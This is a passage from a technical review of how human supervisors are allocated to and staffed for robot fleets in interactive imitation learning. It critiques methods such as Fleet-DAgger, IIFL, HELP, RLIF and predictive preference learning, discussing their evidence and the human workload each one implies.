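Someone or something also has to choose which robot gets help next. Olsen and Goodrich discuss simple rotation, which requires no thought but can leave the robot in most trouble until last. People may choose better than rotation does, but they need more time to search as the fleet grows. Software can avoid the search by scoring each robot's need for attention, but a bad score can be worse than rotation. For example, if the score measures lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even when it should be abandoned.

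Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, learn the score from the operator's own decisions. The operator first controls one robot, and the computer trains a simple policy to imitate those actions. Next, the operator manages four robots that run this policy, watching all of them and taking control of whichever one seems to need it most. A neural network learns a score φ for each robot's state that makes these choices as likely as possible under the formula

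P(operator chooses robot i) = exp(φᵢ) / [exp(φ₁) + exp(φ₂) + … + exp(φₙ)]

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator chooses them with probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. Because the network scores each robot separately, it can score 12 robots as easily as four. In the last stage, the software switches the operator to the highest-scoring robot at regular intervals.

The formula compares robots with each other because an operator who leaves one robot alone may have found another in worse trouble. Swamy and colleagues tested this with a program as the operator, so they knew its true preferences. Their score matched the program's choice among 12 robots 79 per cent of the time. A simpler model, which treated every robot not chosen as needing no help, matched it only 32 per cent of the time.

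Twelve people then guided 12 simulated robots through a video-game maze with hazards and health packs. The robots earned significantly more reward in total when the software chose which one the participant controlled, switching every 15 timesteps, than when the participants chose. Participants also found the work easier when the software chose, rating its ease at 4.50 out of 7 compared with 2.92. In a pilot study, the software only highlighted the robot it suggested, which people tended to find confusing.

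This is good evidence that people lose track of 12 robots and that software can direct their attention better than they can, but weaker evidence that the software improves training. After retraining on the new corrections, the robots' policy was only slightly better with assisted choice than without it, and the difference was not significant. The score also reflects the weaknesses of the policy that was running when the operator made the choices. One participant's model favoured robots near the goal, where that participant's policy tended to fail. If training fixed that weakness, the software would keep sending the operator there until someone collected new choices.

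### Fleet-DAgger step by step

A fleet with several supervisors needs an *allocation policy*, a rule that assigns supervisors to robots at each moment. In *Fleet-DAgger*, the paper that introduced return on human effort (ROHE), Hoque and colleagues describe a family of such rules. At every timestep, the software does the following:

1. It gives each robot a priority score based on the robot's state and the current policy. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.
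2. It leaves supervisors in place if they are in the middle of physically restoring a failed robot (a hard reset).
3. It also leaves supervisors in place if they have been steering a robot for less than a minimum time. Without this minimum, they might have to change robots at almost every step.
4. Once the minimum has passed, a supervisor stays if the robot still has high priority and otherwise becomes free.
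5. It sends each free supervisor to the highest-priority robot that has no help.

All the robots share one policy, so retraining it on one robot's corrections can help the whole fleet. Hard resets get a robot moving again but add no examples for the policy to imitate.

The members of the family differ only in how they calculate priority. Hoque and colleagues propose *C.U.R.*, which stands for constraint, uncertainty and risk. Robots that have violated a constraint come first, meaning they have failed in a way that prevents further progress, such as falling over. Robots whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold come next, followed by those with a high risk of violating a constraint. This definition of risk is narrower than ThriftyDAgger's, which covers any failure to complete the task.

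In this invented example, two supervisors share five robots that turn a cube in their fingers. The threshold is 0.15 for uncertainty and 0.50 for risk:

| Robot | Situation | Uncertainty | Risk | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has dropped the cube | not needed | not needed | 1 |
| B | Unfamiliar grip | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2 |
| C | Unfamiliar grip, cube slipping | 0.18 | 0.80 | 3 |
| D | Familiar grip, cube slipping | 0.05 | 0.70 | 4 |
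| E | Familiar grip, cube secure | 0.03 | 0.10 | no help |

One supervisor puts A's cube back and the other steers B. C and D may drop their cubes in the meantime. B gets help before C, even though C is in much more danger of dropping its cube, because C.U.R. considers risk only after uncertainty. If drops were expensive, an engineer could reasonably put risk before uncertainty.

C.U.R. also has an initial period in which failed robots get no priority. A poor policy soon fails again after a reset, so Hoque and colleagues prefer to leave those robots idle and have the supervisors steer a smaller number of working ones, which produces the data that improves the policy. In their simulations, this period lasted for 2.5 to 25 per cent of the run, depending on the task.

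### A hundred simulated robots

To compare allocation policies, Hoque and colleagues built a public benchmark on Isaac Gym, NVIDIA software that can simulate many robots at once. Its three tasks are making a humanoid walk, making a four-legged robot walk, and turning a cube with a robot hand. Each run lasted 10,000 timesteps and had 100 robots and 10 supervisors, all of them trained programs. Steering a robot took at least five timesteps, and resetting one took exactly five.

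C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rules in all three environments and achieved up to 8.8 times their ROHE. The other rules included adaptations of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, a rule that provided only resets, and a random rule that used about as much human time as C.U.R.

After training, Hoque and colleagues ran the fleet for another 10,000 timesteps, in which supervisors could reset robots but not steer them. The table shows the average number of completed tasks:

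| Allocation during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| EnsembleDAgger for fleets | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| ThriftyDAgger for fleets | not tested | not tested | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The supervisor program steers every robot | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random allocation produced the best policy for the hand and almost matched C.U.R. on the humanoid, where the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. C.U.R. is therefore better supported by how much the fleet accomplished during training than by how much its policy learned. On the hand task, C.U.R. may have used too much human time replacing dropped cubes, which taught the policy nothing. Hoque and colleagues suspect that resetting these robots quickly mainly gave them another chance to drop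 the cube.

The number of supervisors made a large difference in the two walking tasks. A single supervisor for 100 robots did almost nothing but reset them, because they failed faster than one person could restore them. Robots completed more tasks with more supervisors, but only slightly more with 50 than with 25. ROHE was highest with 10 supervisors, which suggests that larger teams gave help the robots did not need.

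### Four real arms and two people

In the physical test, two people supervised four robot arms, each pushing a small cube to a target on its own table. The arms belonged to two robots half a mile apart, and the supervisors steered them over the internet by choosing among four pushes. C.U.R. again had the highest ROHE, the most completed tasks and the fewest resets, but the margins were small.

The gain should be smaller with two people for four robots, since half the fleet can get help at any moment and the choice of robot matters less. Hoque and colleagues also suggest that risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from the exact measurements available in simulation, and that uncertainty is a less useful signal when the supervisors are people. The supervisors were members of the research team, and each method had only three runs of 250 timesteps, so the test provides little evidence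 of how ordinary operators would perform.

The simulations relied on the same assumptions as ROHE, instant switching and perfect awareness. Their supervisors were also all alike and never tired.

Adding the missing switching delay could change the results considerably. Suppose each request for help takes 10 seconds and a supervisor is busy 60 per cent of the time. The average wait in the simple queue is then 15 seconds. If the supervisor also needs 5 seconds to find the right screen and understand the problem, they are busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to 135 seconds. In the simulations, a minimum steering time of five timesteps gave a higher ROHE than a minimum of one or 20. With a realistic delay, the best minimum would probably be longer, because each switch would use up some of the supervisor's time.

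If the supervisor has to walk to the robot, the delay also depends on where the supervisor is. A robot with slightly lower priority may be the better choice if it is next to the one the supervisor has just fixed. *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, by Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, studies this kind of choice, in which one person has to decide which robots to assist.

Supervisors take longer to switch to a robot when they don't fully know its situation. Olsen and Goodrich warn that when software chooses the next robot, the supervisor may need more time to understand the situation because the reason for the choice is unclear. A fleet that uses C.U.R. could reduce this problem by showing whether it called the supervisor because of a failure, uncertainty or risk.

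Fatigue could have a large effect on a busy team even if it slows people down only a little. In the simple queue, if a supervisor who is busy 90 per cent of the time takes 5 per cent longer with each robot, the average wait doubles from 90 seconds to 180. An allocation policy tuned on programs that don't tire would not account for this.

A later paper, *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025), presents an allocation method that accounts for the redundant data large fleets collect and is designed to cope with unreliable network connections. If ten robots get stuck at the same kind of doorway, for example, the tenth correction teaches the policy much less than the first. The paper reports up to 3.37 times the ROHE of earlier methods, but again only in simulation.

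### When several actions are good

In the physical test, uncertainty had the same weakness as variance does for a single robot. It can stay high when several actions are good. Suppose two of the four possible pushes are equally good, and people choose each half the time. A perfectly trained network would give each a probability of 50 per cent. Hoque and colleagues measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when the network gives one action all the probability and two bits when all four are equally likely. Here it would be one bit, and more training would not reduce it, so the robot could keep asking for help in a situation it had already mastered. The programs in the simulations did not cause this problem because they always chose the same action in the same state.

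Several supervisors make this worse, since each may have a different habit. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) adapts fleet learning to supervisors who do the task in different ways. Its method, Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, replaces the usual policy network, which outputs a single action. If half of the demonstrations go left around an obstacle and half go right, such a network tends to output the average and steer the robot straight at the obstacle.

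IIFL instead trains a network to give every possible action an *energy*, E(s, a), which is low for actions that people would take in state s. Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy. The energies define a probability for each action:

π(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To estimate uncertainty, IIFL trains two of these networks on different samples of the data and compares their whole distributions, P and Q, using the *Jeffreys divergence*:

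D(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution approximates another. If both networks give left and right a probability of 50 per cent each, D is 0 and the robot doesn't need help, even though actions drawn from the two networks would often differ. If one network gives left 90 per cent and the other gives it 10 per cent, D is about 3.5, which indicates that the data don't determine which way to go. Z(s) is very hard to calculate when there are many possible actions, but it cancels out when the two KL terms are added.

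Datta and colleagues tested IIFL with four real arms that had to push a cube past an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one supervisor always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The table shows averages over three runs of 150 timesteps:

| Method | Targets reached | Hard resets | ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2.0 | 51.0 | not applicable |
| Energy-based behaviour cloning | 20.3 | 35.3 | not applicable |
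| Fleet learning with ordinary networks | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

Much of the improvement came from the new kind of policy rather than from better allocation. Energy-based behaviour cloning reached nearly three times as many targets as ordinary fleet learning, even though nobody steered its robots during the test. The experiment did not include IIFL with random allocation, so it cannot show how much the new uncertainty estimate contributed.

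A simulation of cube stacking compared IIFL's allocation of supervisors with random allocation. Ten programs supervised 100 robots, using four different ways of grasping the cube. On average, IIFL stacked 26.7 cubes, ordinary fleet learning stacked 7, and IIFL with random allocation stacked none. The policy did not learn during this test, so the result shows that IIFL sent help where it was useful at the time, but not that the help produced better training data.

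IIFL needs 18 times as much computing time as ordinary networks for training and 82 times as much to choose an action, which adds about half a second per action. That delay is acceptable for pushing a cube but too long for catching one. IIFL also assumes that every supervisor is close to optimal. If one supervisor goes clockwise and another anticlockwise, the policy can learn both routes, but if one of them regularly pushes the cube into the wall, IIFL cannot distinguish this mistake from a third route.

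## How many robots does one person supervise in practice?

Training runs on physical robots have grown well beyond the two supervisors and four arms in Hoque and colleagues' test of Fleet-DAgger. Three projects from 2026 trained policies on 12, 16 and 96 robots. The number of robots per person is hard to compare across these projects because the people did different jobs and much of the work took place before the robots started practising.

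### Two people and twelve robots

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory), two people supervised twelve robots running a VLA policy. One of them, the *teleoperator*, steered robots remotely through a virtual-reality interface and never reset a scene. This job can take weeks or months to learn. To insert a test tube, for example, the teleoperator has to slow down and lift the tube high enough to clear the rack.

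The other person, the *floor operator*, watches the robots on site and carries a small wireless keyboard. A takeover works like this:

1. The floor operator presses a key for the robot that needs help, or a prediction model requests the takeover.
2. The robot discards the movements it had planned and waits.
3. The teleoperator gets a notification, and the system sends that robot's camera feed to the VR interface.
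4. The teleoperator gains control as soon as the VR commands reach the robot.

When an attempt ends, the robot locks itself while the floor operator resets the scene. The floor operator often arranges the objects in a way that has caused failures before, so that the next attempt is more likely to produce a useful correction.

This division of labour makes sense if skilled teleoperators are scarce, because it spares them from walking between robots and picking up dropped beakers. Zhai and colleagues argue that it also reduces task switching. That is plausible for the teleoperator but less so for the floor operator, who has to watch twelve robots, call takeovers and reset scenes. A floor operator refilling a beaker at one table cannot closely watch the other eleven robots.

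The prediction model could cover some of those moments. This two-billion-parameter vision-language model learns from the floor operator's key presses. It is trained on camera images taken at the moment of a press, as examples of robots that need help, and on images from normal autonomous operation, as examples of robots that don't. The model may therefore learn to call for help as late as the floor operator does, and failures the operator misses could end up among the examples of normal operation. Zhai and colleagues do not report how accurate the model is or how many takeovers it started, so it is unclear how much watching it can replace.

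### Cutting the recordings

Most of the recordings from the twelve robots contain no human actions. Some of these are useful for training, but a policy that copies them whole also learns the mistakes in them. Once corrections have taught the robot to recover, it can succeed even after several errors. Training on such successes teaches it to repeat the errors and then recover, which wastes time.

HELP uses a second model, VLAC-CUT, to cut the recordings into segments. It estimates progress on a scale where 0 is the starting position, 100 is a completed task and negative numbers are worse than the start. In this invented example, a robot moves the first of four test tubes:

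| Seconds | What the robot does | Progress | Type of segment | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Carries the tube to the rack | 0 to 15 | progress | yes |
| 8–12 | Hits the rim and tilts the tube | 15 to 8 | failure | no |
| 12–17 | Hovers over the rack | 8 to 8 | idle | no |
| 17–25 | Straightens the tube and inserts it | 8 to 25 | recovery | yes |

The policy learns how to straighten a tilted tube without learning to tilt it in the first place.

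VLAC-CUT is much better at recognising progress than setbacks. On a test with 3,515 recordings, its *average precision*, which measures how well it ranks target moments above all others, was 96 per cent for forward steps and 39 per cent for backward ones. The best competing model scored 22 per cent on backward steps. Even with VLAC-CUT, some failures probably still get into the training data.

The model also took a lot of human work to build. Annotators marked progress at about 375,000 points in the videos used for training and testing. If each point took 30 seconds, the marking took more than 3,000 hours. Other projects can reuse the model, so it would be unfair to count all of this work toward the four tasks, but the two operators' hours don't include any of it.

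### What HELP's results show about staffing

Each policy went through two rounds of collection and training, except the one for the stirrer task, which needed only one round. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot dropped the object it was carrying, even if it recovered.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Successes per hour before | Successes per hour after | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
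| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 10 | 42 | 443 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 90% | 13 | 42 | 302 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 95% | 14 | 37 | 652 |
| Put a stir bar and beaker on a stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66 | 112 | 230 |

Throughput, the number of successes per hour, rose to between 1.7 and 4.2 times its original level. The throughput figures appear to exclude reset time, because they almost exactly match the success rate divided by the average length of an attempt. At 29 seconds per attempt, twelve robots doing the stirrer task would finish about 1,490 attempts an hour, which would leave one floor operator 2.4 seconds for each reset. If a reset took 20 seconds, the operator could do 180 an hour, and the fleet would complete about 162 tasks an hour instead of the 1,344 implied by the reported throughput. A faster policy would barely increase the fleet's output unless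 resets also became faster.

Zhai and colleagues also compared HELP with training on human corrections alone. Both versions started from the same policy and used the same number of corrections, but only HELP added the segments selected by VLAC-CUT. The *amplification factor* is HELP's improvement divided by the improvement from corrections alone. In the second round of the microplate task, for example, success rose from 45 per cent to 90 per cent with HELP and to 60 per cent with corrections alone, so the factor is 45/15, or 3. Across seven comparisons, the factor ranged from 1.5 to 3.0 for success and from 1.2 to 3.4 for throughput.

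This is good evidence that adding the robots' own recordings makes human corrections more effective. It is weaker evidence that cutting those recordings helps, because no version used them uncut. HELP's policies had both more training data and better-selected data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

None of the comparisons tests the staffing arrangement, because every version used the same two people and twelve robots. A direct test would compare two specialised operators with two generalists who each supervise six robots, over the same number of hours. Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as improvement per unit of labour and time, but they count corrections instead of hours. They also say the arrangement lowers the operators' cognitive workload, but they don't measure workload. HELP therefore shows that two people can run twelve robots and train good policies,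 but not that this is the best way to use two people or that they could keep it up for a full shift.

### Sixteen robots after hundreds of hours of preparation

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots. Four robots restocked grocery shelves and refrigerators. The other twelve worked in groups of three, with each group brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails or packing shoes. The project builds on SOP, an earlier system that connects a fleet to a central computer, which trains the policy on the robots' experience and sends them updated versions while they work.

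The robots practised for four hours and produced about 60 hours of recordings. A person could take over whenever a robot needed correcting. This method stores human corrections as ordinary experience and rewards them only if the attempt succeeds, whereas π∗0.6 treats them as good.

The trained policy averaged 95 per cent over eight tasks, but this figure combines two different measures. The four grocery tasks, in which each attempt either succeeds or fails, averaged 99 per cent. The four longer tasks averaged 91 per cent on a scale that gives credit for each step, with half credit if the step needed a second try. A robot that completes seven of eight steps but never serves the tea would score 88 per cent, so the share of long tasks completed from start to finish could be well below 91 per cent.

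Wang and colleagues report neither the number of operators nor how often they intervened, so readers cannot calculate how many robots each person supervised. That ratio may matter less than the time people spent on preparation. Before the four-hour run, people had recorded 337 hours of demonstrations and guided robots through another 188 hours of deliberate exploration of failures, for a total of 525 hours. Giving every robot its own supervisor during the run would have added only 64 hours, and halving that staff would have reduced the combined total by about 5 per cent.

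Large fleets also finish attempts frequently. In an eight-hour test of the team's computer system, 16 robots completed 1,604 attempts, or one every 18 seconds on average. A supervisor who labelled every attempt and reset every scene alone would have little time to look for robots in trouble.

### Ninety-six robots without new corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way to expand a fleet without adding teleoperators. Its approach, Collective Experience Learning, starts with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots learn only from actions they performed themselves:

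1. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Successful recordings go into a store shared by the whole fleet.
2. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end.
3. It searches the successful recordings for moments with similar camera images and joint positions, and selects the ten closest matches.
4. It trains the policy more often on the actions in those matches, and on the actions just before and after them.

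When a robot packing a phone box jams the charger against the edge of its slot, the software finds recordings of other robots getting the charger into the same slot, and the policy is trained on those movements. Nobody has to demonstrate the correction, but the policy can learn it only if some robot has already succeeded from a similar position.

The choice of which successful recordings to train on seems to matter a great deal. With 16 robots, training raised the phone-packing policy's success rate from 79 to 87 per cent. When the software ignored the failures and sampled evenly from all successful recordings, the rate fell to 64 per cent.

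When trained with 96 robots, the same policy succeeded in 98 per cent of 120 test attempts on two robots that had not taken part in the training. On all five tasks, the policies trained on the largest fleets scored between 93 and 99 per cent. Larger fleets generally did better, but they also collected more data, because each robot practised for the same length of time. The experiment therefore does not show whether 96 robots working for one day are better than 16 robots working for six days.

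Operators still labelled the attempts, reset the scenes and monitored safety during the 96-robot run, which lasted from 10:37 to 18:30. All the robots stopped from 12:00 to 13:00 while the operators had lunch.

The robots completed 9,834 attempts that day, so during working hours the operators together had to label one about every 2.5 seconds. The main text does not give the number of operators. If labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, the work would total 82 hours and keep 12 people busy all day. At one minute per attempt, it would take 24 people. These rough estimates imply eight robots per person at 30 seconds per attempt and four at one minute, before counting safety monitoring and repairs.

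The robots' idle time gives a rough upper limit on how many people were labelling or resetting at once. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were working at any moment, and only about one of the other 31 was stopped by a fault. If each of the remaining 30 had its own person working on it throughout its pause, 30 people would have been busy at once. The actual number was probably lower, since some robots must have been waiting for a person to become free.

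Repairs added less work than might be expected. The fleet's 30 faults, including dead batteries and lost network connections, took up only 1.3 per cent of the robots' time. When a robot failed, the software restarted its control program while the others continued, but a person still had to reset the scene and fix any broken hardware.

Labels also depend on the operator's attention. The software skips the last third of a second of a failed attempt in case the operator signals the failure slightly late. If the operator ends an attempt ten seconds after the charger jams, the software selects three seconds from after the jam and may retrieve irrelevant successes. An operator who has to judge an attempt every few seconds could easily be that late.

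In an earlier stage of the project, the robots learned from human takeovers, using a version of HG-DAgger for fleets. Success rose at first as robots were added, then levelled off on two of the harder tasks and declined on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that people may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots, but notes that the data also changed with the size of the fleet. The quality of the corrections may also have limited success. When six teleoperators packed phones themselves, they succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, slightly less often than the policy that had learned from human corrections.

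### Remote help for robotaxis

Remote staff who help self-driving taxis also supervise a fleet, but their work differs from training in ways that affect how many vehicles each person supervises. A person giving advice might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a route while the car's software continues to steer. In remote driving, the person steers the car and has to keep watching the road.

Suppose 100 cars each ask for help twice an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds of advice, the requests take 100 minutes of work per hour. Three people could handle them, each supervising about 33 cars and busy 56 per cent of the time. If each request instead took five minutes of remote driving, keeping the same workload per person would require 30 people, or one for about every three cars, even though the cars could be equally reliable in both cases.

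Taxis also avoid the most frequent manual job in robot training, which is resetting the scene. When a robot practises putting a beaker in a refrigerator, someone has to take the beaker out again, but nobody has to return a taxi passenger to the starting point. A taxi company could therefore have far more vehicles per person than a training laboratory, even if its policy were no better.

A useful staffing figure for robotaxis would compare the number of remote assistants on duty with the number of vehicles on the road at the same moment. A company with 60 remote assistants working in three equal shifts has only 20 on duty at a time. The figure should also come with requests per hour and response times, because a company can assign more cars to each assistant by making the cars wait longer for help. Cleaners, roadside crews and staff who review recordings should be counted separately, since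 their work corresponds to resets and labelling in robot training.

### Why the ratios cannot be compared directly

The table includes the earlier four-arm test for comparison:

| Project | People | Robots | Tasks | Human duties during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-DAgger, physical test | 2 | 4 | Pushing a cube to a target | Steering and resets |
| Zhai and colleagues, HELP | 2 | 12 | Four laboratory tasks | Watching, steering and resets |
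| Wang and colleagues, Learning while Deploying | not reported | 16 | Four grocery tasks and four longer ones | Watching and steering when needed |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, largest run | not given in the main text | 96 | Packing phones | Labels, resets and safety monitoring |

Even in HELP, the ratio depends on who is counted. There are twelve robots per teleoperator, but six per person when the floor operator is included. A laboratory that hired only the teleoperator would have no one to handle resets.

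Fleet size is also a poor measure of how many robots are working, since nearly a third of the 96-robot fleet was idle at any moment. A person can also supervise more robots when tasks are longer. If each reset takes one minute, the fan-out formula implies that a person could serve about four robots when attempts last three minutes, but only one or two when attempts last 30 seconds.

A fairer comparison would use the total human hours needed to reach a given success rate. None of the three 2026 projects reports that total in its main results, so their fleet sizes show at most that a shortage of teleoperators need not limit the number of robots. The next limit may be the people who reset scenes and judge attempts.

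## Can cheaper feedback replace a full takeover?

The 96-robot fleet that packed phones improved without takeovers, using only success-or-failure labels and recordings of the robots' own successes. But if no robot has succeeded from a given position, the policy has to find the right movement by trial and error, because a failure label doesn't show what the robot should have done.

A supervisor has several options between a simple verdict and full control. The table lists them in rough order of how much the person has to do:

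| What the person does | What the learner receives | What it must infer | Live watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses stop | The moment when the person objected | Which action was wrong and what to do instead | Yes |
| Rates behaviour as good or bad | One verdict on a clip or attempt | Which steps earned the verdict and what would have been better | No |
| Chooses between two clips or predicted paths | Which one is better | Which difference between them mattered | Only if the robot is about to follow one of the paths |
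| Gives a correction in words | A direction, an object or a next step | How far to move, how hard and when | Only if the robot has to respond immediately |
| Nudges the robot or adjusts part of its motion | A changed movement | Why the person changed it and where else the change applies | Yes |
| Takes over fully | Every action until control returns | Which actions were good and where else they apply | Yes |

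Unlike an ordinary demonstration, a correction refers to something the robot has just done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as an improved version of a particular imperfect motion. The learner can therefore treat the new motion as better than the old one, even if neither is ideal.

The learner can still misread why a person made a correction. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, but the robot's model of human preferences includes only speed and height. The robot might infer that the person wants the arm higher. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) notes that corrections are hard to interpret when the robot's model leaves out what the person cares about.

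### Ten minutes of ratings or ten minutes of takeovers

Suppose a good-or-bad rating takes 3 seconds and a takeover takes 30. In ten minutes, a person can give 200 ratings or perform 20 takeovers. At ten commands per second, the takeovers contain 6,000 actions, while each rating is a one-word answer. Only the takeovers show the learner what to do, but the ratings cover more situations. That helps most when the policy already succeeds sometimes and has to learn which behaviors to keep.

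These invented figures leave out the time spent watching. If each clip lasts ten seconds, watching and rating 200 clips takes about 43 minutes. If the robot needs a takeover every five minutes, the supervisor spends 110 minutes on 20 takeovers, 100 of them watching. The ratings then take much less time, unless the robot can reliably signal when it needs help so that the supervisor doesn't have to watch.

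### Learning from the fact of a takeover

RLIF uses a takeover mainly as a sign that the policy acted badly. It gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. The learning algorithm estimates the sum of future rewards after each action, counting later rewards slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an action just before a takeover is worth −1, and an action ten steps earlier that leads to the same takeover is worth about −0.6. An action that leads to no takeover is worth 0, so the policy learns to prefer it. The person's steering adds more actions to learn from, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

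This suits supervisors who can recognise a mistake but cannot correct it well. In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues simulated such people by giving each supervisor program one model for judging the robot and a separate, often worse, policy for steering it. The table shows the scores for a robot hand that has to rotate a pen, where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random moments | HG-DAgger |
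|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With the least skilled supervisor, RLIF scored more than twice as high as HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's steering. But when that supervisor took over at random moments, RLIF did no better than HG-DAgger. RLIF also did worse when Luo and colleagues gave the supervisor a less accurate model for judging the robot.

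Their theory makes the same distinction between judgement and skill. It limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ the smaller of (best − judgement) and (best − skill) + δε / (1 − γ)

*Best* is the expected return of the best policy, *judgement* is the return of the policy the supervisor uses as a standard, and *skill* is the return of the supervisor's own steering. The last term, which allows for learning errors, grows with δ, the margin the supervisor tolerates before intervening, and with ε, how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's choices. γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the limit contains only the skill term and the allowance for errors. If best, judgement and skill are 100, 90 and 40, the limit before the allowance for errors is 10 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger. The result assumes the supervisor follows the simulated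 rule for intervening, so it may not hold for one who is tired or distracted.

RLIF could also teach a robot to hesitate. A robot that stands still receives no penalties unless the supervisor takes over when it stalls. The rule fitted to real supervisors in *Q-OIL* depended more on lost progress than on stalling, so supervisors using RLIF may need to be told explicitly to step in when the robot stalls.

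With a human supervisor and a physical robot arm, RLIF reached 100 per cent success at fitting the peg after six rounds of interaction, which took 20 minutes including resets, computation and planned stops. It also reached 95 per cent success at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds. The 20-minute total is more useful than a count of takeovers because it includes the time the supervisor spent watching, but Luo and colleagues did not measure workload.

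A person who only presses stop gives even less information. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier navigation system that learned to predict where its user would stop the robot and to avoid those places. That is enough for a delivery robot with another route, but it helps much less when a peg is jammed and the robot has to discover a movement it has never made.

### Choosing between two motions

People can also teach a robot what they want by comparing motions. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and pay little attention to how close it passes to other people. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), software detects which aspects of a task the demonstrations left unclear and generates two simulated motions that differ in those aspects. The person then chooses the better one. In some conditions, a short message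 also names the aspect to compare.

The software scores each motion by a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop and to the person. It assumes that people are more likely to choose the motion with the higher score, with the formula that Swamy and colleagues used for operators choosing among robots. Each answer changes the estimated weights. The learner receives information about the goal but no movement to copy, so the robot must already be able to plan and follow a suitable path. The features must also include whatever the person cares about.

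Twelve participants answered ten questions about each of two unclear aspects in every condition. Naming the aspect led to better estimates of the weights and lower reported workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. But some participants disliked judging one aspect in isolation, and one was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others. In simulation, focused questions helped at first. When only one aspect was unclear, however, the results later declined because the answers gave no information about how to balance that aspect against the rest.

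Merker and colleagues compared the workload scores with those of 12 other people, who had corrected a robot by physically guiding its arm in an earlier study. Average physical demand was 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that was not statistically significant. Excluding physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing was clearly less physically demanding, but the comparison provides little evidence that it required less attention. With only 12 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

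Merker and colleagues also tested their question-selection method in simulation, where it improved the results by an average of 13 per cent after five questions. That figure does not account for how long each answer takes, and some questions may take much longer than others.

### Extending one correction to predicted states

The researchers behind AIM have also developed a method that turns each takeover into several comparisons. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, describe how it works for a simulated car:

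1. The policy proposes an action, such as steering straight ahead.
2. The software predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating that action. It draws the path on the screen.
3. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes the controls and, for example, steers left.
4. The software stores this action as an example to imitate.
5. It also records that steering left is better than going straight, both in the current position and in each of the next four predicted positions.

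One human action therefore produces one example and five comparisons. People who see the predicted path intervene early and steer the car away from danger, so without the comparisons the recordings would contain few of the dangerous positions that the policy might reach alone.

For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β × [log π(human action | s) − log π(policy's action | s)])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an action in position s, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss is about 0.76 if the policy is four times as likely to go straight as to steer left, and about 0.63 if those odds are reversed.

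The number of predicted positions has to be a compromise, and four worked best in the driving tests. If there are too few, the comparisons miss much of the danger, but if there are too many, the software recommends steering left where the person would have straightened the wheel.

Five students with driving licences and gaming experience trained simulated cars for 10,000 steps. With predictive preference learning, they steered for 2,900 steps, and the resulting policy succeeded in 76 per cent of test drives. ThriftyDAgger took 3,200 human steps and succeeded in 45 per cent. PVP, the human-gated method from the AIM comparison, took 4,900 human steps and had a success rate of 46 per cent.

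Training took about 12 minutes. If each step took the same time, the students spent about three and a half minutes steering and the rest watching. Cai and colleagues argue that showing the predicted path reduces cognitive load, because the supervisor no longer has to imagine where the car is heading. This is plausible, but they did not measure workload.

They also ran tests with programs as supervisors, where the only measure of effort is the number of expert actions. In a table-wiping task, their method reached 80 per cent success with 200 expert actions, while PVP reached 58 per cent with 2,300. In a task of placing a metal ring over a cylinder, their method reached 51 per cent and PVP 35 per cent, but the two used almost the same number of expert actions, 48,000 and 49,000.

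The method depends on good corrections and reasonable predictions. Many of the human corrections in *Q-OIL* were poor, and with this method one bad correction would produce five misleading comparisons. The predictions need not be perfect, at least for driving, where using a simple vehicle model that treated all other traffic as stationary reduced success only from 81 to 78 per cent. Predicting what a jammed peg will do is harder, and Cai and colleagues tested their method only in simulation.

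### Correcting a robot in words

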